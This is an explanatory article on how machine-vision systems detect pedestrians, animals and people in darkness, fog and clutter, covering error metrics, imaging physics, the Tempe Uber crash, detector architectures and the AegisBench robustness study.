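# Machine vision that detects targets in poor visibility and acts without human confirmation

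## The path from image to action, and the errors along it

Machine vision combines cameras, or sensors such as radar and thermal imagers, with software that finds and names the objects in their output. In many uses a person checks the result before anything happens, as when a radiologist examines a marked spot on a scan or a guard reviews flagged video. Other machines act without anyone confirming that the target is really there. A car brakes for a pedestrian, a wind turbine stops for an eagle, a trap sprays toxin on a feral cat, and some weapons strike a vehicle. These machines often work at night, in fog or among undergrowth, where images are poor, and a misread image can lead to a wrong action within a second or two.

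A car driving at night on an unlit country road might detect a dark upright shape near the verge and, moments later, brake hard. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes every step from image to braking in SMIRK, an open pedestrian-braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and only in clear daylight, but the steps would be much the same at night.

Radar first detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their present speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector, a neural network trained on labelled images. The network divides the image into a grid. For each cell, it proposes rectangles, called bounding boxes, around possible objects, and gives each box a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. SMIRK's only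 class is pedestrian. A box counts as a pedestrian if its score passes 0.448, a threshold the developers chose to limit false reports to about one per thousand images.

The detection must then pass two more checks. A second network rejects images that differ too much from the training pictures, and a set of hand-written rules rejects impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both, the software sends the brake signal, always at full braking power, without any input from the people in the car. The image analysis took a median of 22 milliseconds in testing.

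Each step from image to action can fail separately. The camera may record only noise where a person is standing. The network may propose no box, assign the wrong class, or assign the right class with a confidence score of only 0.44. The action can also fail even when the earlier steps succeed. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at nearly its full speed of 16 metres per second.

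### Detecting, classifying, identifying

People use "recognise" for three different tasks. Detection means reporting that an object is present and where it is in the image. Classification means deciding what kind of object it is. Identification means determining which individual it is or what its status is, such as whose cat it is, or whether a man in a field is a soldier and, if so, whether he has surrendered.

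The tasks need different amounts of detail. In the late 1950s John Johnson, a US Army scientist, had volunteers look at scale models through image intensifiers and measured how many pairs of lines the device had to resolve across the model. One pair was enough for an even chance of noticing that something was there. Telling a person from a car took about four, and telling one particular car from another took more than six. A line pair needs two pixels on a digital display, so these figures correspond to roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels. They describe human observers who succeed half the time and do not apply directly to a neural network, though the order of difficulty very likely does. Some questions of status cannot be answered from an image at any resolution, such as who owns a cat, which may be recorded only in a microchip.

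A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that correctly detecting an object may do little to prevent a collision. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the crash second by second. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle. Using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, it then labelled her "other", meaning unknown, then vehicle, switched between the two several times, and then changed to bicycle, "other" and bicycle again.

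The labels mattered because the software discarded an object's track whenever its class changed. Without a track, it treated the object as stationary. If the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough, the software predicted that the object would continue along its own lane. As a result, it did not recognize that the woman was fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the collision, although the sensors had by then followed her for more than four seconds. The case is good evidence of how a classification error affects later steps, but it is poor evidence about cameras in the dark because the recorded labels came from radar and lidar. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its class changes.

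The importance of classifying a target correctly depends on the action. A car should stop for a moose and an elk alike, so *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) scores its detectors a second time with all animals merged into one class, because finding the animal can matter far more than naming it correctly. Detection without the right class is useless for a trap that poisons cats and must spare native wildlife. A weapon that correctly classifies a truck may still have no information about whose truck it is.

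### Counting the errors

The object that a system is set to act on is its target. A miss is a target that is present but goes unreported. A false alarm is a reported target where there is none. A misclassification is a real object reported as the wrong kind of object. Suppose a night test of a pedestrian-braking system yields 1,000 images, with these (invented) results:

| What the image holds | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as another object | Nothing reported | Total |
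|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 80 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| One other object (a deer, a bin) | 30 | 140 | 30 | 200 |
| Empty road | 10 | 20 | 670 | 700 |

The system left 15 pedestrians unreported and took 5 more for something else. For the brakes there is no difference, since the car does not slow in either case, so the count of misses is 20. On the other side, the system reported a pedestrian on 10 stretches of empty road and misclassified 30 deer and bins as pedestrians, which makes 40 false alarms. An engineer would want to keep these groups apart, because a detector that produces no box needs a different repair from one that produces the wrong label. The usual measures merge them:

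- Recall is the share of real targets that the system reports: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of reported targets that are real: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- Specificity is the share of non-targets that the system correctly leaves alone: 860 of 900, or 95.6%.
- False alarms per image are 40 in 1,000, or 0.04.

Recall is TP / (TP + FN), precision is TP / (TP + FP) and specificity is TN / (TN + FP), where TP is the number of true positives (correctly reported targets), FP is the number of false positives (false alarms), FN is the number of false negatives (misses) and TN is the number of true negatives.

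All four numbers come from the same system on the same night. At a specificity of 95.6%, one brake command in three would be unnecessary, because non-targets outnumber pedestrians nine to one in this test. Precision depends on that ratio. SMIRK's detector reached a precision of 99.5%, but 97% of its test images held a pedestrian, a proportion not found on any country road. At 0.04 false alarms per image, a camera that delivers ten images a second would produce 24 false alarms a minute, though many would be repeat detections of the same object, such as a bin, in successive frames.

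Specificity also does not suit a detector that draws boxes, because an image contains a practically unlimited number of places with neither a pedestrian nor a box, and these cannot sensibly be counted as successes. It works in the table because each image counts once, as a whole. Borg and colleagues state that true negatives are meaningless in their case, and they set their limit in false positives per image instead. Specificity is usable where a machine classifies countable things one at a time, such as animals walking past a trap.

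### Box overlap and mean average precision

Counting correct detections requires a rule for when a reported box is close enough to the real object. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the reported box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box usually counts as a true positive if its IoU is above 0.5, a convention that *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) traces to the Pascal VOC detection challenge.

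This IoU threshold is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector reports a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the left. The shared area is 3,000 pixels and the combined area 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the box counts as a hit. If the box were 5 pixels further left, the IoU would drop to 0.45 and the box would count as a false alarm. Errors in a benchmark only partly overlap with errors on the road. Borg and colleagues show two boxes around real pedestrians, with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4, and point out that braking would have been right both times.

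The main score reported for most detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of average precision (AP) over all classes. For example, a detector viewing four pedestrians might report five boxes, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, of which the third and fifth are false alarms. To calculate AP, the boxes are admitted one by one from the highest score down, and precision is recorded each time another pedestrian is found. Precision is 100% for the first two pedestrians. It is 75% when the third is found, because one of the four boxes admitted by then is false. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which counts as zero. AP is the mean of these values over the whole range of recall, (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. COCO, a widely used benchmark, also averages over ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, as the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object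 Detection* (2018) describes.

A deployed system runs at only one threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the detector in the example misses two of the four pedestrians and raises no false alarms. At 0.5, it misses one and raises one false alarm. The AP is 0.69 in both cases. Halving all five scores also leaves the AP at 0.69, because the order of the boxes does not change, but the detector then reports no pedestrians at a threshold of 0.5. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) lists both problems among the deficiencies of average precision, which is insensitive to the confidence scores themselves and does not indicate which threshold to use.

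SMIRK is a real example. Its detector had an AP of 0.9942 on two test sets, but at the working threshold it missed 191 of 135,139 pedestrians in one and 4,255 of 202,712 in the other, a miss rate about fifteen times as high. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the AP. It is less alarming than it looks, because nearly all of the extra misses were children more than 80 metres away, beyond the range for which the developers had set requirements.

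A detector's score also does not measure how the rest of the system performs. On the second test set, SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972.

Omitting a detector's operating point matters more at night. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) object that AP and mAP do not specify the operating point used in deployment, and they give preliminary measurements of performance at that point. Using clear-day driving images, they set the detector's threshold so that it missed at most 20% of objects. At night, the same detector with the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. Lowering the threshold until misses fell back to 20% resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

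### Who can stop the action

The consequences of an error depend on how people are involved. Under human confirmation, a person approves each detection before the machine acts. For example, a trap might send a ranger a photograph and wait for an answer. Under supervision, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In the third arrangement, nobody can intervene in time, either because nobody is there or because the action is over too quickly.

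When a car steers itself while the driver watches the road, the driver is supervising it. A turbine that shuts down when a camera detects an eagle normally acts before anyone could review the image, but an operator can restart it after a mistaken stop. A toxin-spraying trap in the bush acts with nobody present, and the toxin cannot be recovered once sprayed. If a drone selects its own target after launch, its operator cannot intervene without a link to the drone and enough time to use it.

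A supervising driver can guard against SMIRK's misses but hardly against its false alarms. Borg and colleagues rated both of the system's hazards for how well a driver could control them. They rated controllability as high when the system misses a pedestrian, because the driver can still brake. If the system brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, the driver has no chance to counteract it.

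Supervision also requires time and attention, and both were lacking in the Tempe crash. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software delayed braking for one second after recognising an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system didn't alert the operator when this delay began, and its audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

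## What darkness, fog and clutter do to an image

Even a well-trained detector can use only the information that reaches it. In the dark, too little light reaches the camera, and random noise obscures small differences in brightness. A longer exposure helps. Fog can shrink those differences while leaving the image bright. Clutter can hide a target even in a sharp, sunlit image because the background contains many similar shapes, and a longer exposure doesn't fix this.

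### Darkness

Light reaches a camera as photons that arrive at random. A pixel that collects an average of 10,000 photons per exposure may count 9,900 in one frame and 10,080 in the next, even if the scene has not changed. This fluctuation, called photon noise or shot noise, comes from the light, so even a perfect camera would record it. Its typical size is the square root of the average count, which is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100 photons. For an average count of N, the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N, so it grows only with the square root of the light collected.

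Photographers measure light in stops, and each stop down halves it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) use a loss of 4.47 stops as the darkest setting in *AegisBench*, a test of detectors that look for missing people from drones. They describe it as a dim dusk exposure, well short of darkness. Even so, it leaves about 22 times less light and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of that, about 4.7 times.

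If a pedestrian's coat sends 800 photons to one pixel and the hedge behind it sends 1,000 to the next, the difference is 200. The combined noise of the two pixels is √1,800, or about 42, so the difference is 4.7 times the noise. With 22 times less light, the counts fall to about 36 and 45. The difference and the noise are then both about 9, and two pixels can no longer reliably show where the coat ends. A pedestrian close to the camera may still be visible, because averaging over 100 pixels of coat and 100 of hedge makes the difference ten times larger relative to the noise. Small and distant objects cover fewer pixels, so they disappear first.

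The camera's electronics add read noise each time they read out a pixel, and its size doesn't depend on the light. With a read noise of r, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes N / √(N + r²). If r is 5, the coat's difference from the hedge drops only from 4.7 to 4.6 times the noise in good light, but from 1.0 to 0.8 in the dim case. In still darker scenes, read noise dominates and the ratio falls in proportion to the light, which is faster than the square-root decline in brighter scenes.

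A camera can recover the lost light by keeping its shutter open longer. To make up 4.5 stops, a 2-millisecond exposure has to lengthen to about 44 milliseconds. A camera on a car in a gentle bend might turn 10 degrees a second. At 32 pixels per degree, the scene smears by less than one pixel during the short exposure and by 14 during the long one, enough to blend a distant pedestrian into a hedge. Raising the gain instead avoids the smear but amplifies the noise along with the signal.

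The harm done by motion blur depends on the size of the target. In AegisBench the strongest motion blur is 100 pixels long in one set of photographs and 16 in the other, while most of the people in both sets are between 32 and 96 pixels across. The same nominal setting therefore smears most people in the first set over more than their own size but only softens their outlines in the second. Human viewers seem to tolerate noise better than blur. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a review from the US Sandia National Laboratories, describes a 1981 experiment in which Air Force photo-interpreters ranked 250 scenes by how easily they could interpret them. Adding noise to a blurred image affected their judgement much less than adding blur to a noisy one.

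### Fog, smoke and dust

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the camera. They also scatter light from the sky, the sun or street lamps into the camera, which gives fog its own brightness. A formula that goes back to a 1924 paper by the German meteorologist Harald Koschmieder combines the two effects:

I = Jt + A(1 − t)

I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would record there in clear air. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera unscattered, from 1 in clear air to 0 in opaque fog. A is the airlight, the brightness of the fog itself. Transmission is given by t = exp(−τ), where the optical depth τ measures how much scattering material lies between the object and the camera. In uniform fog, the optical depth is the distance multiplied by a scattering coefficient, so each further metre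 removes the same fraction of the remaining light.

The thickest smoke in AegisBench has an average optical depth of 1.39, which makes t about 0.25. Suppose a coat of brightness 0.2 is in front of a wall of brightness 0.6, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the smoke has an airlight of 0.8. The coat appears at 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.65, and the wall at 0.75. The difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, and it would shrink to the same quarter of its original value with any airlight. Contrast relative to the wall's brightness falls further, from 67% to 13%, because the airlight brightens both.

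Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance over which 5% of the light gets through. When that distance is 100 metres, an object reaches an optical depth of 1.39 at about 46 metres, where a quarter of the original difference in brightness remains. At 93 metres only a sixteenth remains. If the car were travelling at 16 metres per second, SMIRK, the simulated braking system, would first pass an image to its detector 64 metres from a standing pedestrian. At that distance in such fog, about 15% of the difference would be left.

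Software can in principle undo this loss by estimating t and A, subtracting the airlight from each pixel and dividing the remainder by t. But at a transmission of 0.25, the division also multiplies the noise by four, and the airlight has already added photon noise. Estimating t is also difficult, because t depends on distance, which an ordinary camera does not measure.

The formula simplifies real fog, which drifts in patches, and so do tests that rely on it. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, add ten strengths of artificial fog to footage of drones by varying a single scattering coefficient. They have no measured distances, so they make the fog densest at the centre of the image and thinner towards the edges, and they warn against reading this pattern as depth. Their coefficients, from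 0.05 to 0.14, indicate how severe the fog is but cannot be converted into visibility in metres.

At night, much of the airlight can come from a car's own headlights, which light up the droplets just in front of the camera. Full beam can therefore make the view worse, because it adds airlight near the lens while little of the extra light reaches a distant pedestrian and returns to the camera.

### Glare, rain and snow

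Glare can destroy information outright, because a pixel can record only so much light before it saturates, and everything brighter comes out as the same white. Light from a low sun or an oncoming headlamp also scatters inside the lens and veils neighbouring pixels, much as airlight does. Sunlight reflected off water can saturate drone images too. The strongest simulated sun-glint in AegisBench saturates 19% of the image, compared with about 1% at the mildest level.

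Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets and fall fast enough to leave bright streaks across a frame. Distant rain also slightly dims and blurs the background. Passing snowflakes cover parts of the target and shine brightly in headlights. Because raindrops and snowflakes move, whatever they hide in one frame may be visible in the next. A drop or a crust of snow on the lens blocks the same part of every frame.

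### How much detail an observer needs

Even on a clear day, a more distant object covers fewer pixels, so the image holds less information about it. The Johnson criteria, a set of line-pair figures from John Johnson, are the best-known attempt to state how much detail an observer needs. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991), a report for the US Air Force, describes the procedure. Johnson moved a model away until an observer could only just detect it. He then put a bar pattern of the same contrast at the same distance and made the bars finer until the observer could no longer separate them. The number of line pairs, or cycles, that fitted across the model's smallest dimension was the resolution needed for detection. He repeated this for each harder task.

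| Task | Average over nine objects | Truck | Standing soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect: something is there | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Judge its orientation | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Recognise its class | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Identify the type within the class | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The criteria count the line pairs that an observer can resolve, and a pixel count can greatly overstate that number. A person 40 pixels wide spans up to 20 resolvable line pairs on a clear day. In fog or darkness the finest bars merge first, and an observer may be able to resolve only two or three pairs across the same 40 pixels. The criteria thus put the effects of distance, noise and low contrast on one scale, which helps explain why engineers adopted them so widely.

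For more or less detail than these averages, Sjaardema and colleagues give a formula that grew out of a 1974 paper by Johnson and Walter Lawson. If N is the number of cycles across the object and N50 the number needed for a 50% chance, the probability of success with unlimited time is

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50)

The probability of recognising a target is about 94% with twice the detail needed for an even chance, and 11% with half the detail needed. The detail an observer can resolve is inversely proportional to distance, so an observer with an even chance of recognising a deer at 100 metres would have only about one chance in nine at 200 metres in equally clear air.

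Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the test images in *SynDORBench* around a European standard for video surveillance, which requires 25 pixels per metre of scene to detect a person, 62.5 to observe, 125 to recognise and 250 to identify. Their simulated camera, a common wide-angle type with a 1080p image, provides 43.8 pixels per metre at 23 metres. By the same geometry, its resolution falls to the detection limit at about 40 metres and is high enough to identify people only within about 4 metres. Johnson's figure for detecting a soldier is equivalent to about 6 pixels per metre, if the soldier is half a metre wide. The standard requires about four times as many, at least partly because it aims at reliable detection, while Johnson's figure is for a 50% chance of detection.

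Johnson's numbers are less precise than their decimals suggest. He tested models in a laboratory, did not publish the individual readings, and said little about his observers. Donohue estimates that the averages are accurate to within about 25%, before allowing for other sources of error. The number of cycles needed also depends on viewing angle. In the 1974 experiments, recognising a battleship took about 3 cycles from the side and 5.5 from the front, though a single observer made those judgements. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the criteria "fundamentally flawed". The criteria depend only on the finest detail that a device can resolve, so two cameras with the same limit receive the same score even if one shows all coarser detail with much better contrast.

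These figures describe human observers, but they also suggest roughly the most a designer should expect software to get from an image. If a trained person with unlimited time has a one-in-nine chance of recognising an animal in a picture, a claim that software recognises it reliably needs unusually good evidence.

### Clutter, occlusion and camouflage

Johnson's original figures also didn't account for the background. A cat among ferns is much harder to find than one on a bare lawn, even if both cover the same number of pixels and are equally bright.

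Clutter is difficult to measure. An obvious candidate is the standard deviation of brightness over the whole picture, but it fails on simple scenes. An image that is half bright sky and half dark field has a very large standard deviation and no clutter at all. In 1982 David Schmieder and colleagues solved this by dividing the scene into square cells about twice as high as the target, calculating the variance of brightness within each cell, averaging the variances and taking the square root:

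clutter = √((σ₁² + σ₂² + ... + σₙ²) / n)

In this formula, σ₁ is the standard deviation in the first cell and n is the number of cells. The sky and the field now contribute almost nothing, except where a cell straddles the horizon, while shrubs the size of the target contribute a lot. Dividing the target's difference from its background by the result gives the signal-to-clutter ratio.

Schmieder and colleagues found that, for a 50% chance of detection, observers needed a resolution of 0.5 cycles in low clutter (signal-to-clutter ratios above 10), 1.0 in moderate clutter (ratios between 1 and 10) and 2.5 in high clutter (ratios below 1). Johnson's figure of one cycle for detection matches the moderate case. With the same camera, an observer could therefore detect an object five times as far away in a plain scene as in a heavily cluttered one. For an 80% chance of detection, observers needed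 0.75 cycles in low clutter and 5.0 in high clutter.

Clutter resembles noise in these formulas but behaves differently over time. Photon noise changes from frame to frame, so averaging ten frames of a still scene reduces it by a factor of about three. Averaging doesn't reduce clutter such as the ferns, which stay in the same place in every frame. Clutter also causes both missed targets and false detections. In a 1998 study that Sjaardema and colleagues summarise, observers of more cluttered infrared scenes needed more resolution and also reported more objects that weren't there.

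Occlusion hides part of a target and leaves the rest unchanged. A child stepping out from behind a parked van may show only a head and one shoulder, even in perfect light and at full contrast, and no exposure setting can recover the hidden part. Camouflage lowers the signal-to-clutter ratio by making the target's brightness, colour and texture resemble those of its surroundings. A tabby cat in dry grass can be hard to see even without fog.

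Contrast alone, then, is a poor guide to difficulty. In a 1970 experiment by Erickson and Hemingway, about 20% more observers found vehicles in foliage than on sand, although sand has less texture and a measure of texture alone would have predicted the reverse. AegisBench offers a cleaner comparison for machines. Its heaviest smoke and heaviest dust leave almost the same spread of brightness in the image (0.0475 and 0.0489) and have nearly equal optical depths (1.39 and 1.43), yet one detector found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust. The simulated smoke is grey, while the dust is brown, patchier and grainier. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these differences mattered.

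### What other sensors measure

Other sensors avoid some of these losses by measuring something else.

| Sensor | What it measures | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Reflected light from the sun or lamps | Darkness, glare, fog, smoke |
| Image intensifier | The same faint light (often with some near infrared), amplified | Near-total darkness, bright lamps, fog |
| Thermal camera | Infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature | Thermal crossover, dense fog, heavy rain |
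| Lidar | Time for a laser pulse to return | Fog, snow, dark or distant surfaces |
| Radar | Distance and speed from reflected radio waves | Fine detail, weak reflectors, still objects among other still objects |

An image intensifier can multiply faint light thousands of times, but it doesn't remove the random fluctuation in the photons that arrive. If a patch of the scene yields an average of nine photons, with a typical fluctuation of three, the brightened patch still flickers by a third. This makes the picture visibly grainy on an overcast, moonless night.

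A thermal camera needs no light, which makes it the natural choice for finding people and animals at night, but it can only distinguish objects that differ in apparent temperature from their background. A parked car cools faster than the stone wall behind it during the night and warms faster in the morning sun, so at some point in the morning, and often again in the evening, the two reach the same temperature and the car fades from the image. This effect is called thermal crossover. People and other warm-blooded animals are less prone to it, but clothing and fur keep their outer surfaces closer to air temperature, and on a hot afternoon the ground can reach the same temperature as those surfaces.

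Performance drops steeply near crossover, as a 2004 formula reproduced by Sjaardema and colleagues shows. In moderate clutter, an observer with a thermal camera needs 6/ΔT² + 0.75 cycles for a 50% chance of detection, where ΔT is the temperature contrast in degrees. That is about 1.4 cycles at 3 degrees and 6.75 at 1 degree. ΔT combines the object's average difference from the background with the variation within the object, so a car with a hot bonnet and cold doors can remain visible when its average temperature matches the road's.

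A thermal camera often works well through smoke because most smoke particles are smaller than the wavelengths it records. Fog droplets can be as large as those wavelengths or larger, so the camera's advantage over an ordinary one shrinks as fog thickens. When drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours, dense fog and light precipitation reportedly made both thermal and ordinary cameras less effective, according to Levy Birkental and colleagues.

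Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does not impair it and can even help by removing sunlight. Fog puts it at a disadvantage because its pulse has to cross the fog twice. If the optical depth is 1.39 in each direction, a quarter of the pulse reaches the object and a quarter of the reflection returns, leaving one sixteenth of the signal it would receive in clear air. Droplets close to the sensor also send back echoes.

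Radar is the sensor least affected by fog. Car radars typically use waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. These waves pass through fog with little loss, but their length limits the detail radar can resolve. An antenna 10 centimetres wide can separate directions only to about 0.04 radians, which is 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, while a camera with 32 pixels per degree has a pixel every 3 centimetres at that distance. Radar can therefore detect an object ahead and measure its distance and approach speed, yet give little idea whether it is a pedestrian or a signpost. Speed helps to distinguish a moving car from its surroundings, but a stationary car is harder to tell apart from bridges, barriers and drain covers, which also return strong echoes and do not move.

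## How detectors work on degraded images, and why they miss objects

A detector uses whatever detail remains in a dark or foggy image to produce a short list of boxes around likely objects. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks that follow roughly the same steps. They compute features, propose boxes, score them and remove duplicates. A faint object can be lost at any of these steps.

### From pixels to boxes

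Features are numbers that measure how strongly a pattern appears at each place in the image. To compute them, the network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives a large number wherever a dark area borders a brighter one to its right. Training sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's boxes come close to the ones people drew on the training images. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier layers, so edges combine into outlines, and outlines into something like a head above shoulders.

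The feature maps also get coarser from layer to layer. In a typical detector, the coarsest map has one cell for every 32-by-32-pixel block of the image, so a person 32 pixels wide is about one cell across. Detectors also use finer maps, mainly for small objects.

The network uses these maps to propose far more boxes than there are objects, and gives each box a confidence score for every class. Several boxes usually cover the same object. A procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. If three closely overlapping boxes on one pedestrian score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, only the first is kept. When two pedestrians are so close together that their boxes mostly overlap, the procedure may delete one pedestrian's box, even in perfect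 light.

### Two stages, one stage, or a transformer

Faster R-CNN, which Shaoqing Ren and colleagues introduced in 2015, detects objects in two stages. The first stage takes standard boxes of several sizes and shapes at each place on the feature map, estimates how likely each is to contain an object of any kind, and passes on the highest-scoring candidates, often about a thousand. The second stage extracts the features inside each candidate, assigns a class and adjusts the edges of the box. If a person is barely visible in the image and the boxes around them score too low in the first stage, the detector misses them because the second stage never processes those boxes.

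Detectors in the YOLO family ("you only look once") are fast because they predict boxes and classes for every cell of a grid in a single pass, with no separate proposal stage. SMIRK's detector works this way. Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, ran several detectors on a Jetson Nano, a small computer suitable for vehicles. The fastest YOLO model, YOLOv8n, processed about 26 frames a second, compared with about 4 for Faster R-CNN.

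DETR, which Nicolas Carion and colleagues published in 2020, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has a fixed number of slots, called queries, and each outputs one object or nothing. A mechanism called attention lets every query use features from the whole image. During training, each labelled object is matched to only one query, and a second box on the same object counts as an error. The network therefore learns to avoid duplicates and needs no non-maximum suppression. RT-DETR is a faster descendant.

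### Why features learned in daylight respond weakly

Fog, like smoke, shrinks the differences in brightness that the filters measure. In the smoke example, the difference between the coat and the wall falls from 0.4 in clear air to 0.1 in smoke. Suppose an edge filter measures this difference, subtracts a learned offset of 0.15 and sets any negative result to zero, as most networks do after each filter. Its output is 0.25 in clear air but zero in smoke, so later layers receive nothing to build an outline from. The value 0.15 is invented, but learned offsets like it help a network ignore faint, irrelevant texture.

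Most networks also rescale their features between layers, but once deployed, many do this with averages stored during training. If those averages come from sunny images, the rescaling does not correct for a dark image, and the effect of the darkness persists through the network.

Filters tuned to fine texture respond to noise everywhere in an image, including on blank walls. Even when some features remain detectable, they may form a combination that never appeared in training images of people, such as a dim torso without visible legs. Engineers call a difference between training and working conditions a distribution shift.

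One way to find out how much of a failure comes from the detector and how much from the image is to run several detectors on the same degraded images, and then retrain them. This is hard to work out by reasoning alone.

### AegisBench

Vinaykumar and Kamasani, both high-school students, did both in their preprint AegisBench. Apart from one check on real night photographs, all its degraded images are simulated. The work is still unusually careful, and they have released their code and every result.

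The study used two sets of drone photographs made for search and rescue. HERIDAL shows wilderness from high altitude, with 337 people in 101 test images. SARD shows actors playing lost or injured people from lower down, with 1,097 people in 862 test images. The study applied nine simulated conditions to both sets, each at three strengths, which makes 28 conditions with the clean images included. It tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on both sets under every condition, 168 tests in all. For each detector and dataset, it used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on clean images. This threshold was kept fixed across all conditions, since a drone crew would also have to set one before the flight.

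At the strongest setting, the three detectors found these shares of the people:

| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glint on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Standing floodwater | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Firelit haze | 9–40% | 10–41% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Muddy water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0% | 33–48% |
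| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The simulation scales rain streaks and motion blur to the size of the frame, so both are far longer in HERIDAL's larger images. This, rather than altitude, probably explains most of the contrast between the two columns for rain and blur.

In low light, recall fell to zero for all three detectors on both datasets at an exposure loss of about 4.5 stops. Much of the decline had already occurred at the mildest setting, a loss of 1.6 stops, where Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR found none. All three received the same images, so the people were still detectable in many of them, and the difference came from the detectors.

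Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked several other explanations. A threshold set too high could produce a zero by rejecting correct boxes with low scores, but mean average precision, which doesn't depend on one threshold, collapsed too. RT-DETR's fell from 0.835 to 0.001 on HERIDAL at the mildest setting, and at the darkest setting no detector scored above 0.010 on either dataset. An unlucky training run could also produce a zero, so they trained YOLOv11 on SARD three times from different random starts, and all three versions scored zero at the darkest setting.

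The SARD-trained YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people in 300 real night images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs. This agrees with the simulation but can't confirm it, because the images show city streets under artificial light and the detector was not tested on VisDrone's daytime images. It might have done badly on those too.

The published settings are another reason to be cautious about the zero result. The simulation dims the darkest images to 4.5% of their original light, then adds read noise with a standard deviation of 0.028. If both figures use the same scale, on which white is 1 before dimming, a surface of brightness 0.2 ends up at 0.009, about a third of the noise. That is far noisier than an image from a decent camera at dusk. At the mildest setting, the same surface would be at 0.066, more than six times the noise at that setting, so the failures at milder settings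 are better evidence against the detectors than the zero is. The paper leaves open whether dimness or noise causes the failures.

Eje and colleagues tested pothole and speed-bump detectors on artificially darkened road images, and no detector's score fell to zero. At the darkest setting, RT-DETR kept 37% of its score on clean images and Faster R-CNN kept 28%, the reverse of their order in AegisBench. The darkening method strongly darkens mid-tones but leaves pure white unchanged, so some strong contrasts survive. The researchers had first lowered the brightness by a uniform shift, and one YOLO model's score at "dusk" fell from 0.88 to 0.056. They judged those images unrealistic and changed the method, after which the same model scored 0.855 at dusk. Whether detectors appear to fail or cope at a given light level may therefore depend mostly on the method used to darken the images.

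### The silent miss

When the detectors tested in AegisBench missed people in degraded images, they mostly drew no box at all. The boxes that remained were usually still in the right place. For YOLOv11 on SARD, the measured agreement between boxes on clean and degraded images was at least 0.78 in every condition where any boxes remained, even when few did. An operator can notice a box that has drifted onto a bush, but a missed person leaves no box to check. If the detector misses everyone in the frame, its output looks the same as it would for an empty field.

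The higher a detector's recall, the more strongly an empty result indicates that nobody is present. If one frame in ten contains a person and false alarms are too rare to matter, an empty result at 89% recall lowers the chance that somebody is in the frame from 10% to about 1.2%. At zero recall, the chance remains 10%, even though the log lists the area as searched.

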